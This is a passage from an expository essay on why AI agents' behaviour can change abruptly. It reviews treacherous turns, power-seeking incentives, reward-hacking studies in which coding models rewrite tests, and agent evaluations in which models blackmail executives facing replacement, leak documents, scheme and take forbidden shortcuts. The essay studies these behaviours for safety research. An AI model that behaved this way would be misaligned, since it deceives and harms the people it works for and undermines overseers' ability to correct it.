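The essay also describes how such an agent's behavior could change abruptly. With 1,000 rounds of search, it might usually find a plan its designers like, but with 10,000 it might usually find the harmful one. A better model could have the same effect. If the model leaves out how a human in the grid affects the outcome, the agent finds no benefit in interfering with that person, but once the model includes this, the best plan can change at once. These are illustrations, not measurements, but they answer part of the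 objection, because an agent that plans well may never go through the trial and error that would have given its designers many chances to notice the problem.

### When more options change the best plan

Bostrom also describes a turn that need not involve any pretense. Suppose an AI's goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first, it can do this only by being helpful. Later it becomes intelligent enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more fully, and implanting them becomes its best plan.

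Arbital's *Context disaster*, an entry in an online reference work, states the problem semi-formally. Let U be the AI's objective and V be what people truly value, with V = 0 if nobody runs the AI at all. The AI first chooses the plan π₁ with the highest expected U from a narrow set of plans. Later it chooses π₂ in the same way from a wider set. The danger is that

V(π₁) > 0 but V(π₂) < 0,

where these are expected values. If the wider set includes all the old plans, and the AI's estimates of them have not changed, its best expected U cannot fall. But V can fall by any amount. Suppose that ordinary help produces 10 smiles a day and is worth 5 to people, while a drug produces 50 smiles and is worth −100. When an AI that maximizes smiles discovers the drug, its score rises by 40 and people lose 105.

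Arbital distinguishes this case from a treacherous turn by what the AI expects at the start. In the smile example, the AI and its programmers can both expect the first plan to turn out well for people. In a treacherous turn, the programmers expect the plan to turn out well, but the AI already knows it won't.

The entry gives reasons to expect U and V to diverge as the number of options grows. If U only approximates V, the plan with the highest U is likely to be one where U overstates V, and a wider search can find larger overstatements. Extreme values also often lie at the corners of the set of options, as in the bakery's problem, and people may never have considered the options there.

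The philosopher John Danaher raised a "safety test objection" to such worries: developers could test an AI rigorously in a constrained environment before releasing it. He also worried that, if this doesn't work, no amount of evidence could rule out a treacherous turn. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, replied with an analogy. Suppose someone is due to give you a billion dollars on Wednesday, in a deal that would let a con artist steal ten billion from you instead. You would learn nothing by asking them for five-dollar bills on Tuesday, because an honest person and a con artist would both hand them over. Yudkowsky accepts that other evidence could help, such as records of the AI's reasoning.

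We can use the earlier numbers to see when the analogy applies. At p = 0.1, our agent cooperates, and so does an agent that places no value on defecting successfully. Their behavior differs at p = 0.5, so a test at that value could tell them apart, unless our agent is waiting for better odds.

### What makes seeking power rational

Joe Carlsmith (2025), in the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, asks when it would be rational for an AI to seek power in ways that people did not intend, which he calls *going rogue*. The AI has to be able to make plans and choose between them, its behavior has to come from that planning, and it has to stick to the plan it chooses. It also has to consider a rogue plan, and it has to care about some outcome in the world over a period long enough to gain power and use it. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit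 from more computers but have no time to get them.

Carlsmith thinks people often neglect the remaining conditions, which concern incentives. An AI may have *some* reason to seek power and still have better reasons not to. He compares its best rogue option with its best alternative, using four quantities:

- *satisfaction* (N), the value of the best non-rogue option
- *ambition* (A), the value of the power it would gain
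- *inhibition* (I), how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get that power
- *failure aversion* (F), how much it dislikes trying and failing.

*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, his earlier essay on the subject, lists the probability of success as a separate factor. If we treat all of these as numbers on one scale, going rogue is better when p(A − I) − (1 − p)F is more than N. When A − I is larger than N, this means

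p > (N + F)/(A − I + F).

The first example had N = 10, A = 100, I = 0 and F = 50, which gives 0.4. Changing one number at a time moves the threshold:

| Change | New threshold |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction rises from 10 to 40 | 0.60 |
| Ambition falls from 100 to 30 | 0.75 |
| Inhibition rises from 0 to 40 | 0.55 |
| Failure aversion rises from 50 to 200 | 0.70 |

If inhibition is above 90, even certain success is worth less than cooperating, so no value of p is high enough.

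Carlsmith's own example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system and steal about $10 million. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it, but would have to live on the run afterward. With our original numbers, stealing is worth 25 and her job is worth 10, so she steals. If her dislike of lying and stealing counts for 40, stealing is worth only 5, and she keeps her job.

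Carlsmith distinguishes *option control*, which shapes what an AI can do, from *motivation control*, which shapes what it wants. Better security lowers p without changing the objective, while teaching an AI to dislike lying changes the objective itself. He thinks the field has focused too much on extreme versions of each, since people usually keep one another honest with a mix of both.

Much of the classic writing on AI risk assumes an AI that could take over the world very easily. Carlsmith points out that such an AI can almost ignore the penalty for failure. In our example, a penalty above 80 deters the agent at p = 0.5, but at p = 0.99 it would have to be above 8,900. An AI with many routes to power can probably also find one that its inhibitions don't block. Even a slight preference for having power could then be enough to make it try to take over.

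When takeover is harder, the case for expecting an AI to go rogue is much less clear. Carlsmith's earlier essay imagines someone who wants to spend the next week with family and to make one paperclip. Taking over the world would let this person check the paperclip repeatedly, but would mean a month away from home. Carlsmith considers it disturbingly plausible that very rapid progress could give one AI an overwhelming advantage. But slightly weaker AIs would already have changed the world before that AI arrived, perhaps in ways that made takeover harder.

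### Sudden or only steep

How much warning people get depends partly on how quickly the chance of success rises. *Continuity Assumptions*, a 2022 essay by Jan Kulveit, contrasts a jump with a steep but continuous slope, like the courier's randomized rule. Kulveit thinks many disagreements about AI safety stem from whether people expect a jump or a slope. On a slope, there are systems in between, such as an AI that has some tendency to deceive but is still bad at it. Developers could test remedies on these systems and slow or pause training when test results start to change steeply, though Kulveit does not claim that this would make AI safe.

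Even if p rises slowly, the agent in the first example still switches all at once at p = 0.4. Its value gap shrinks gradually, from 45 at p = 0.1 to 15 at p = 0.3, but someone who watches only its behavior sees no change until the switch.

Behavior can still give early warning if agents differ. Suppose some have a failure aversion of 20 and others of 200, with the other numbers unchanged. Their thresholds then range from 0.25 to 0.7, and the first agents to defect are fairly likely to fail. Copies of a single model might not provide this warning, because they may all have the same threshold.

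Some critics of the continuous view point to jumps in language models' abilities during training. Kulveit suggests that a jump may look smaller when plotted against the effort spent on learning instead of calendar time. One reader of the essay imagined an AI that goes from a preschooler's intelligence to superintelligence in 24 hours, which is continuous but leaves people almost no time to react. Kulveit replied that developers could still stop the training if they had set up fast enough oversight. Another reader noted that the long-run outcomes of a fully continuous system can jump as a parameter changes, as the lake does at its tipping point.

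Another objection was that even slow progress eventually produces an AI that can overpower everyone. The AI from the day before may be almost as capable, but it could not have done this, so its good behavior is limited evidence of how its successor will behave. Kulveit answered that no single AI has this power now, and it may be best to keep it that way, at least until people understand alignment much better.

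## A traffic controller that stops the cars it was meant to merge

Link's best plan changed when it gained a new weapon. An agent's behavior can also change because the agent gets better at optimizing, even if its task stays the same. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, using four simulated settings: road traffic, an epidemic, diabetes treatment, and the video game Riverraid.

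Pan and colleagues trained each agent to maximize a *proxy reward*, a measurable score used in place of what the designer wants, and then scored its behavior by the *true reward*. An agent is *reward hacking* when it earns a high proxy reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. They tried nine proxies, with neural networks of different sizes.

| Setting | Proxy reward | Did true reward fall as networks grew? | Was the fall sharp? |
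|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | No | |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short commutes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Penalizes harm to health too little | No | |
| Epidemic | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives too little weight to smooth movement | No | |
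| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | |
| Diabetes | Counts health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

Pan and colleagues call the four sharp falls *phase transitions*, because the agent's behavior changed in kind. In the epidemic, for example, agents with larger networks imposed restrictions much earlier. This kept intensive care use and average restrictions low, but strict rules may anger people who see few signs of infection, and the proxy did not measure that anger.

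### Higher speed, longer commutes

In the highway case, cars from a ramp try to join a busy road. A neural network controls some of the cars, and simulated human drivers control the rest. The network sets the acceleration of each of its cars based on the positions and speeds of that car and the cars just ahead and behind. The designer mainly wants short commutes, but the proxy rewards average speed.

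Smaller networks let their cars merge, which slows the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks stop their cars on the ramp. The highway cars greatly outnumber the stopped ones, so average speed rises, but the average commute gets longer because some passengers are stuck.

In an example with invented numbers, ten cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp, each with ten kilometers to go. If the ramp car merges, all eleven drive at 50 km/h. If the ramp car stops, it waits until the simulation ends an hour later, and the other ten drive at 60 km/h.

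| Ramp car | Average speed | Average commute |
|---|---|---|
| Merges | 50 km/h | 12 minutes |
| Stops | 54.5 km/h | 14.5 minutes |

With n cars on the highway, stopping gives an average speed of 60n/(n + 1), which equals 50 when n is 5. An agent that maximizes average speed would merge when n is four and stop when n is six. Stopping shortens the average commute only when n is more than 24, so maximizing the proxy leads to the wrong action when n is between 5 and 24.

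### A new optimum or a better search

In this example, more traffic changes which action is best. Pan and colleagues kept the road and the proxy fixed but varied the network's size. Across the four settings, their largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as their smallest.

They also trained the Riverraid agent for longer, which at first raised both rewards and then lowered the true one. In traffic, finer control of acceleration lowered the true reward but left the proxy reward about the same. In the epidemic, testing more people for infection also left the proxy reward about the same, and the true reward tended to fall slightly.

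Longer training doesn't change any policy's score, so it can only help the agent find a higher-scoring one. Finer control and better information give the agent new options, so the best policy can change, as it did when the courier's van could ford the river. A larger network may have both effects, since it can represent more policies and may learn more easily. Pan and colleagues group these effects as "optimization power". *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) separates what a class of policies allows from what a particular search method finds with a given budget.

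The proxy reward rose rapidly at the phase transitions. The best score can't jump just because one option's score overtakes another's, so a sudden rise suggests that the larger networks either had a new option or found one that the smaller networks had missed.

On the highway, the second explanation seems more likely. Even a tiny network can represent a controller that always brakes, since its output never changes. If the large networks' policy was roughly this simple, the small ones could have represented it too but didn't learn it. But the large networks may have held cars back more selectively, in a way that a small network can't represent. One could test this by training a small network to copy a large one's driving and checking whether it gets the same proxy reward.

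The changes may also be less sudden than they look. Pan and colleagues built their test cases from networks of different sizes, with only 10 to 23 per task. If ten sizes are spread evenly over a thousandfold range, each network is about twice as large as the one before. A steep but gradual change within one doubling would then look like a jump.

The harm is easier to confirm than the threshold. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) trained agents on the highway proxy with five random seeds. These agents had a median true reward of about −57,400, compared with −2,280 for a policy modeled on human driving and −930 for agents trained on the true reward. The study was not designed to compare network sizes, so its results don't show whether there is a threshold.

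### Trying to detect the bad controllers

Pan and colleagues saw little warning before the phase transitions, so they tried to detect harmful policies without using the true reward. Their detectors compare a suspect policy with a *trusted policy*, a small or medium network that people have checked. Each detector runs the suspect policy, compares the actions the two policies would take in the same situations, and turns the differences into a score.

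The researchers measured how often each detector gave a randomly chosen problematic policy a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would achieve 50 percent. On the highway task, the three detectors they reported achieved 53, 55 and 71 percent. The best of these achieved 88 percent on the epidemic task but only 57 percent when the proxy measured speed near the merge. Each detector was below 60 percent on at least one of the five tasks.

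The task was also easier than real monitoring would be, because the researchers left out policies they couldn't clearly label as acceptable or problematic. A more basic difficulty is that a policy can differ from the trusted one because it is better.

### Coding models that cheat on their tests

More recent work finds similarly abrupt changes in language models that learn to write code. These models earn rewards when their programs pass tests, and some learn to get incorrect programs past the tests.

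In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) let two small models rewrite the function that tested their code, but didn't prompt them to. A program received a reward of 0.5 if it compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. In the first ten or so training steps, the models often rewrote the tests, but their own solutions failed the new versions. They then mostly tried to solve the problems honestly. Around step 25, they started replacing the tests with print statements that always pass, and this soon became their main strategy. Both models showed this pattern across five random seeds.

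With easier problems, one model, Phi-4-mini, kept solving them honestly. The other, Llama-3.2-3B, solved fewer and still went back to cheating. Phi's change in behavior resembles a switch in that a world condition, the difficulty of the problems, changed while the reward formula didn't. But the easier problems probably changed only which strategy the training found. Successful cheating earns 3.5, the most that an honest solution can earn, so cheating was at least as good as honesty on the easy problems too.

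Training can produce an abrupt change even when the incentives have no threshold. Suppose a model at first cheats about once in a thousand attempts, and the odds of cheating double every five steps because training reinforces each success. The model cheats in about 6 percent of attempts at step 30, 50 percent at step 50, and 94 percent at step 70.

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, found an early sign of such a change. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on flawed tests. Its score on those tests climbed to 0.86, while its score on a complete set of tests peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12. At different points in training, they showed the model a fixed set of solutions and asked whether each was correct, whether the flawed tests would accept it, and how the model might exploit those tests. While visible cheating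 was still rare, the model got better at answering these questions, and its answers helped predict later cheating.

More capable models don't always look worse. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) evaluated coding agents with visible tests that check features one at a time and hidden tests that check whether the features work together. Nearly all the agents did very well on the visible tests, and stronger models had a smaller gap between their visible and hidden scores. The researchers treat this gap as a measure of reward hacking. But an agent that honestly tries and fails to make the features work together will also have a large gap, so the measure partly reflects skill. The review *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) does not infer any general effect of model size from such comparisons, because the models also differ in training and other respects.

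### Finding the turning point in advance

*Goodhart's law* holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can predict the point at which further optimizing a proxy starts to do harm.

The error ξ = M − G is the difference between the proxy M and the true goal G. A search for high values of M finds cases where G is high, ξ is high, or both. If extremely large errors are rarer than extremely large values of G, more optimization keeps helping. If extreme errors are more common, the search increasingly finds errors, and G can fall. Telling which case applies requires knowing how often extreme errors occur, which Maier and colleagues argue is impossible because nobody can write G as a formula. They acknowledge that the mathematical results they rely on hold only for particular families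 of distributions.

It is plausible that nobody can write down everything people want. But people can sometimes measure G without a formula, for instance by judging a sample of a model's answers. When they can't, they may still be able to limit how wrong the proxy could be.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, show how such a limit can help. They describe each policy by how often, and how soon, it takes each action in each state. The possible policies then form a shape with flat sides and corners, like the bakery's possible plans, and the proxy and true rewards each point in a direction. If the angle between those directions is less than 90 degrees, moving a policy in the proxy's direction raises both rewards at first. When the policy reaches a side of the shape, it has to turn, and its new direction may lower the true reward. Such a drop occurred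 in 19.3 percent of their experiments.

The policy changes direction along this path but doesn't jump. In one example, the final policy jumps to another corner, but only because the researchers change the proxy, and therefore the objective.

If you know an upper limit on θ, you can stop as soon as the proxy rises more slowly than the sine of that limit times its fastest possible rate. For a limit of 30 degrees, you would stop when the proxy rises at less than half its fastest possible rate. This rule prevented every drop in the experiments, but it lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It also offers no protection if θ is larger than the assumed limit.

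Laidlaw and colleagues prove a similar guarantee using r, the correlation between the proxy and true rewards under a familiar policy such as human driving. Measured in standard deviations under that policy, the gain in true reward is at least

(1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)D)),

where D measures how far the new policy's behavior departs from the familiar one. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1. If D is 1, the true reward rises by at least 0.5. If D is 4, the formula gives −0.25, which no longer rules out harm. Human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on a ramp, so D is very large for a controller that does this, and the formula gives no assurance that it is safe. If the familiar policy never does something that the new one does, the guarantee doesn't apply at all.

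*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) predicts when cheating will take over in a coding model's training, defined as the first training step where the model cheats in at least half of its attempts. Its simulator tracks the chances that the model solves each problem, cheats on it, or does something else. It uses past training runs to estimate how a reward for a solution to one problem changes the model's behavior on the others. It can then simulate a new run before that run starts.

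Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a small model and used it to predict eight different ways of training a larger one. Its estimates of the median onset were off by 11.3 percent on average, compared with 23.5 percent when the researchers used five real runs of the planned training to estimate the onset in other runs. Knowing how often a model cheated at the start was not enough to predict the onset.

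These results show that the claim by Maier and colleagues is too strong as a general rule. It is more convincing where nobody can recognize the harm, because Deng and colleagues need both a reliable way to detect cheating and earlier runs on the same set of problems. Maier and colleagues suggest stopping optimization early enough to leave a safety margin, but nobody can tell whether the margin is large enough without knowing something about where the turning point is.

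### How much a safe proxy would have to contain

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask what would keep a proxy safe when an extremely capable agent optimizes it. In their model, the designer fixes the proxy in advance, and it scores only outcomes. The agent then learns exactly how its world works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

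They define a catastrophe by comparison with two other agents. The first knows nothing and does little good or harm, like a robot with an untrained network that falls over. The second knows everything about its world but pursues an arbitrary goal, and it may rearrange the world disastrously. A result is catastrophic if its expected true reward falls below a threshold V, set somewhere between what these two agents achieve.

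To stay above V, the proxy must contain at least K/p bits of information about the true reward. Here p is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the worlds it might face, and

K = V log₂(V/q) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − q)),

where q is slightly above the expected reward from pursuing an arbitrary goal.

If V is 0.5 and q is 0.01, K is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes. That is a lot of information about preferences, but it is not obviously impossible to supply. The requirement becomes hopeless only if p is much smaller or good outcomes are far rarer. Marklund and colleagues expect it to be hopeless in practice. They suggest that describing one safe outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to describe millions or billions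 of such outcomes in case some are unattainable.

The theorem also assumes that you can't infer anything about the true reward of one outcome from the reward of another. On the highway, knowing that a 12-minute commute is good wouldn't help you judge a 13-minute one. A second theorem allows groups of outcomes to share the same reward, but still treats the groups as independent. Real preferences have more structure than this, so a designer may be able to convey them with less information. The experiments by Pan and colleagues can't show whether this is true, because their agents had far from complete knowledge of their worlds.

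The theorem doesn't show that harm would appear suddenly as the agent became more capable. Marklund and colleagues do prove what they call "Goldilocks' Law", which holds under a mild condition when there are finitely many policies and outcomes. However little information the designer can provide, there is some proxy and some limited amount of optimization with which an agent gets a better expected result than an agent that knows nothing. The proof shows that this amount exists, but not how to find it.

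They also suggest letting designers revise the proxy as they see what the agent does. In the invented highway example, stopping the ramp car raises average speed by about 4.5 km/h, so a penalty of 5 km/h per stopped car would make merging the best action again. But the new objective would have its own indifference points, and with twelve cars on the highway, the agent would stop the ramp car.

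## Language-model agents tested under changed conditions

The coding models in the last section behaved differently because training had changed them. Researchers also test language models after training, changing a model's instructions, files and tools while its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed. A *language-model agent* is a model that can act through tools, for instance by sending emails or running programs. If such an agent maximizes a fixed objective, its behavior should switch when a change in its situation makes another action serve that objective better.

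But an agent with fixed weights may not have a fixed objective. Suppose a company instructs an agent to put American interests first, and a tester deletes that instruction. If the agent's objective is to follow its instructions, the deletion changes only the conditions it acts under, and an abrupt change in behavior reflects the same objective. If the agent adopts whatever goal it reads, the deletion changes its objective. The agent may also have no single objective and just continue each text in a way that its training made likely.

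The evidence so far only partly fits an optimizer with thresholds. Agents often respond to goals, blocked options and whether an action is useful. But they also respond to small changes in wording, and to where a sentence appears in the text, in ways that a fixed objective does not easily explain. Some of the most striking results also come from scenarios that researchers tuned until models misbehaved.

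### Removing the goal or the threat

In 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of tests on 16 models from several developers. Each model managed email for a fictional company. In the best-known test, the researchers instructed each model to serve American interests. The model then learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and was about to replace it with a model that had opposite goals. The researchers counted how often each model tried blackmail. They then removed the goal conflict, and finally the threat of replacement too.

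| Model | Goal conflict and threat | Threat only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 0% |

In a separate test with a goal conflict but no threat, the models could leak confidential documents to a rival company. GPT-4.1 leaked them in 99 percent of runs, Claude Opus 4 in 57 percent, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 4 percent.

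GPT-4.1's seemingly abrupt drop from 80 percent to about zero came after several things changed at once. To remove the goal conflict, the researchers deleted the instruction to serve American interests, changed the company's plans and described the replacement differently. The results show that goals and threats affect these models' behavior, but not which change had the most effect or whether the objective stayed the same.

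The researchers had also rewritten the prompts repeatedly to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. They closed off alternatives, for example by implying that nobody could reach the chief executive in time. Most of the other models also blackmailed at high rates, so the result isn't specific to those two. But a model that blackmails under these conditions may behave well when it has another way to reach its goal.

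It is also unclear whether the models took the scenario to be real. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider this question before acting, it blackmailed in 55.1 percent of the runs where it stated that the situation was real and 6.5 percent of those where it stated that it was in a test. Tests may therefore understate how often a model would misbehave in real use, though what it writes about its situation may not reflect what drives its actions.

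*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) explains that tuning also makes comparisons unreliable. Suppose a model misbehaves in about 5 percent of runs on average, but the rate varies with accidents of wording. Researchers write 100 versions of a scenario that includes a threat and keep the one with the highest rate, 30 percent. If they then rewrite that version without the threat, the rate will probably fall toward 5 percent even if the threat had no effect. The paper calls this *circular analysis*.

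The same problem affects a larger set of tests by Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *SchemeArena*. The researchers gave five agents ordinary tasks in 400 scenarios and measured *scheming*, the covert pursuit of a goal that the user does not share. Adding a long-term goal such as self-preservation sharply increased scheming in all five. But the researchers had first run each scenario with such a goal and a hint to pursue it, and kept only the scenarios in which at least one model schemed. This selection probably exaggerates the goal's effect, although selection alone is unlikely to explain a large increase in all five agents.

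### Twelve factors at once

Järviniemi and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, designed their study to limit this problem. They built 11 environments in which a model could do something its users would disapprove of, such as hiding a message that recommends discontinuing the model. They independently varied 12 factors, six of which are "strategic", meaning they should matter to an agent that pursues goals.

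| Strategic factors | Non-strategic factors |
|---|---|
| A stated goal | Instructions to avoid misaligned actions |
| A conflict between the model's goal and people's goals | Instructions to act independently or to consult people |
| A threat to replace or restrict the model | Instructions on how to reason |
| Human review of its actions | Amount of irrelevant material |
| Whether misbehaving would achieve its purpose | Date of the scenario |
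| Whether people can see its reasoning | Name of the tag that marks its reasoning |

At first the models almost never misbehaved, so these researchers had to adjust their scenarios too. But they tested each adjustment on random combinations of factors and randomly chosen models, so that the tuning would not favor, for example, the versions with a threat. They then collected 628,653 samples from 23 models.

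They reported the effects as odds ratios. The *odds* of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so a 20 percent chance has odds of 0.25. An *odds ratio* is the number by which a change multiplies the odds. If a goal conflict has an odds ratio of 2, it raises the odds from 0.25 to 0.5 and the probability from 20 to 33 percent. For a model that misbehaves 1 percent of the time, the same odds ratio raises the rate only to about 2 percent.

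The formula they fitted is

P(misbehavior) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(b + c₁ + … + c₁₂))).

Here b sets the starting rate for a given model and environment, and each c is the effect of one factor's current setting. Adding 0.69 to the sum doubles the odds.

The courier who chooses partly at random follows a rule of the same form. About four more seconds of delay on the bridge doubles the courier's odds of taking the tunnel, whatever the odds were before. So if a language-model agent is an optimizer with some randomness, an odds ratio measures how much a factor changes the agent's value gap, relative to the amount of randomness.

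To compare the two groups of factors, the researchers measured how much each group improved the formula's predictions. In an example with invented numbers, the strategic factors alone improve the fit by 50, the non-strategic factors alone by 45, and all 12 together by 90. The strategic factors then contribute 50 if they are added first and 45 (90 minus 45) if they are added second. Their average contribution is 47.5, or 53 percent of the total. In the actual results, the strategic factors' share was also slightly over half, and it was between 30 and 70 percent for most of the 17 models with enough data.

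The researchers acknowledge that it is hard to say whether half is a lot, since the share depends on which factors they chose and how prominent they made each one. Not all of the non-strategic half is evidence against a fixed objective, because an agent whose objective includes following instructions should respond to an instruction to avoid misaligned actions. The factors with the largest effects included that instruction, the one about acting independently, a stated goal, and a goal conflict. The name of the reasoning tag, which should make no difference under any sensible objective, had very little effect. Irrelevant material made Anthropic's models misbehave more and Meta's less.

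The researchers also sorted the models into four groups by capability. The strategic share did not clearly rise or fall with capability. The most consistent trend was that more capable models were more sensitive to goal conflict, though models of similar capability varied a lot.

Goal conflict had the largest effects on the Claude 4.5 models, especially in an environment where a user asks the model to send an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips. These models almost always did as the user asked when there was no goal conflict, but often held the email back and asked the user for clarification when there was one. That may be sensible caution when people disagree. These models also remarked more often than others that they might be in a test, so the evidence for the trend is modest. The most capable group included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and developers have since released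 stronger models.

GPT-5 never misbehaved in 10 of the 11 environments, but a rate of zero gives little information about where a threshold lies. In the other environment, where the model reviews automated security decisions, it misbehaved in 30 percent of runs, though some of those cases may have come from confusion about the task.

### A step or a slope

These experiments cannot show whether behavior jumps at a threshold. Most of the strategic factors had only two settings, so a jump and a steady change would look the same. Fitting the logistic formula doesn't help distinguish them, because the formula can match any two rates exactly.

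Averages can also hide jumps. If an agent switches abruptly in each of ten environments, but at a different threat level in each, the average rate rises in ten small steps and looks nearly gradual.

Researchers have to change one condition in small steps to see a threshold. Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) did this with Meta's Llama-3.3-70B in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*. They gave 40 agents a choice between 50 tokens for certain and an even chance of n tokens or nothing. An agent that maximizes its expected number of tokens should switch to the gamble at n = 100, but these agents switched at about 125.

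A fixed objective could produce this. An agent that values x tokens at about x^0.76, so that each extra token is worth slightly less, would also switch at 125.

The second task was the *ultimatum game*. Another player has 100 tokens and offers the agent some of them. If the agent refuses, both get nothing. The agents started accepting offers at about 30 tokens, whereas an agent that only wanted tokens would accept any offer. An objective that counts only the agent's own tokens cannot explain both results, though one that also includes fairness might.

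Small changes in wording could move the threshold a long way. A "barely risky" prompt had no effect on the lottery, but a "slightly risky" one lowered the prize at which the agent switched to the gamble from about 125 tokens to between 20 and 25. At a prize of 25, the agent gives up a certain 50 tokens for an even chance of 25 or nothing. No agent that wants more tokens would do that, however much it likes risk. The prompt seems to have made the model play the role of a gambler instead of making it slightly more willing to take a good bet.

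Other changes to the prompt had milder effects. Asking the agents to reason before answering moved the lottery switch to about 140. Changing the mix of worked examples left the lottery switch between 97 and 101 but gradually moved the ultimatum game threshold between about 10 and 40.

### Whether misbehavior has to be useful

An optimizer has no reason to break a rule if it gains nothing by it. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested whether the usefulness of breaking a rule affects how often agents do it. Each of its seven tasks has an official route and a shortcut that breaks a rule. In one task, a team's budget is too small to keep its cloud service at full speed. The agent can reduce the team's usage and ask for more money, or it can take credits from another team without approval. The researchers ran ten models three times on each of eight versions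 of every task.

The agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 percent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it.

Two of the eight versions permitted the shortcut, but it helped with the task in only one of them. The agents took it in about 8 percent of runs when it helped and 0.5 percent when it didn't. Because both versions permitted the shortcut, this difference is good evidence that its usefulness affected whether agents took it. But the comparison is based on fewer than 20 cases, and it does not show that agents break rules for gain, since neither version forbade the shortcut.

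Blocking the official route had the largest effect. When the rules forbade the shortcut, agents took it in 4 of 210 runs with the official route open and in 37 of 210 with that route blocked, an increase of 15.7 percentage points (odds ratio about 11). This resembles the bridge closure in the courier example, because an option disappears instead of slowly getting worse.

The models reacted differently to the same obstacle. In the budget task, GLM-5.1 transferred 500 credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. A review of the transcripts confirmed that the shortcut was a means of completing the task in 83 of the 86 cases. In 74 of those 83, the agent had tried the official route first.

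In a follow-up with the two Gemini models, the agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official route was blocked. Adding a reminder of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18, as did adding an approved way to report the problem. The reminder mainly changes what the agent reads, while the reporting channel gives it a new option, so sensitivity to wording and goal pursuit could both influence how often agents take the shortcut.

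Järviniemi and colleagues found less evidence that usefulness affects whether models misbehave. In some of their runs, misbehaving could not achieve its purpose, for example because a second person was checking the same material. This had only a small effect, which they take as some evidence that consequences do not strongly drive the behavior. They also note that the models may not have noticed that misbehaving was pointless, because the clues were subtle while the goal conflicts were several paragraphs long.

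The effect can be large when the agent is already inclined to scheme. Elstner, summarizing *Evaluating and Understanding Scheming Propensity in LLM Agents* (2026), reports almost no scheming in four realistic settings, with a highest rate of 3 percent for Gemini 3 Pro Preview in one setting. Prompt text that the researchers wrote to encourage independence and pursuit of goals could produce high rates, but text from commercial products rarely did.

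With one added piece of text, Gemini 3 Pro schemed in 59 percent of runs when its developers might delete its weights and its analysis would decide the outcome. The rate fell to 3 percent when it faced replacement instead of deletion, and to 7 percent when its analysis was only one input among several. An optimizer could behave this way because its expected gain from scheming depends on how much it stands to lose and how likely it is to change the outcome. If either is small, the gain may not outweigh the risks.

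### Stakes, feedback and punishment

In *Instrumental Choices*, agents took the shortcut equally often whether the task was of ordinary importance or critical. An optimizer would do the same when both routes lead to completion, because raising the value of completing the task makes both routes more valuable by almost the same amount. Agents completed about 99 percent of the tasks whose official route was open, nearly always by that route. Higher stakes should favor the shortcut when the official route is blocked, but none of the eight versions combined a blocked route with critical stakes.

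In *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the stakes agents faced and the feedback they received. Agents ended with a harmful action in 88.2 percent of runs when stakes were low (minor fines) and 70.3 percent when stakes were high (deaths or major losses). The rate was 98.7 percent when agents received only minor warnings and 64.1 percent when the simulated environment firmly rejected harmful actions. Agents that weigh consequences would show the same pattern, although firm rejection may also have made harmful actions harder to carry out.

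Wording had effects of a similar size. Leaving the goal implicit reduced the rate from 70.3 to 44.2 percent. Telling agents to reason as utilitarians, who judge actions by their total benefit, raised it to 98.7 percent. The rate was 57.6 percent when the prompt made the agent responsible for the outcome and 76.9 percent when it made the user responsible. Agents could be treating responsibility as a real drawback, or they could just be following the tone of the prompt.

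The rates are weak evidence of how agents behave in ordinary use, because Wang and colleagues had a program rewrite each scenario until the conflict was sharp enough, and the agents could choose from only six actions, half of them harmful.

Punishment can fail even if an agent is an optimizer. In the simulated society of *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), an agent called Anchor received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept committing crimes. Its profile included an instruction to create conflict, and in its written reasoning Anchor treated being reported as more conflict rather than as something to avoid. If Anchor's objective rewards conflict, a sanction that creates more of it gives Anchor no reason to stop.

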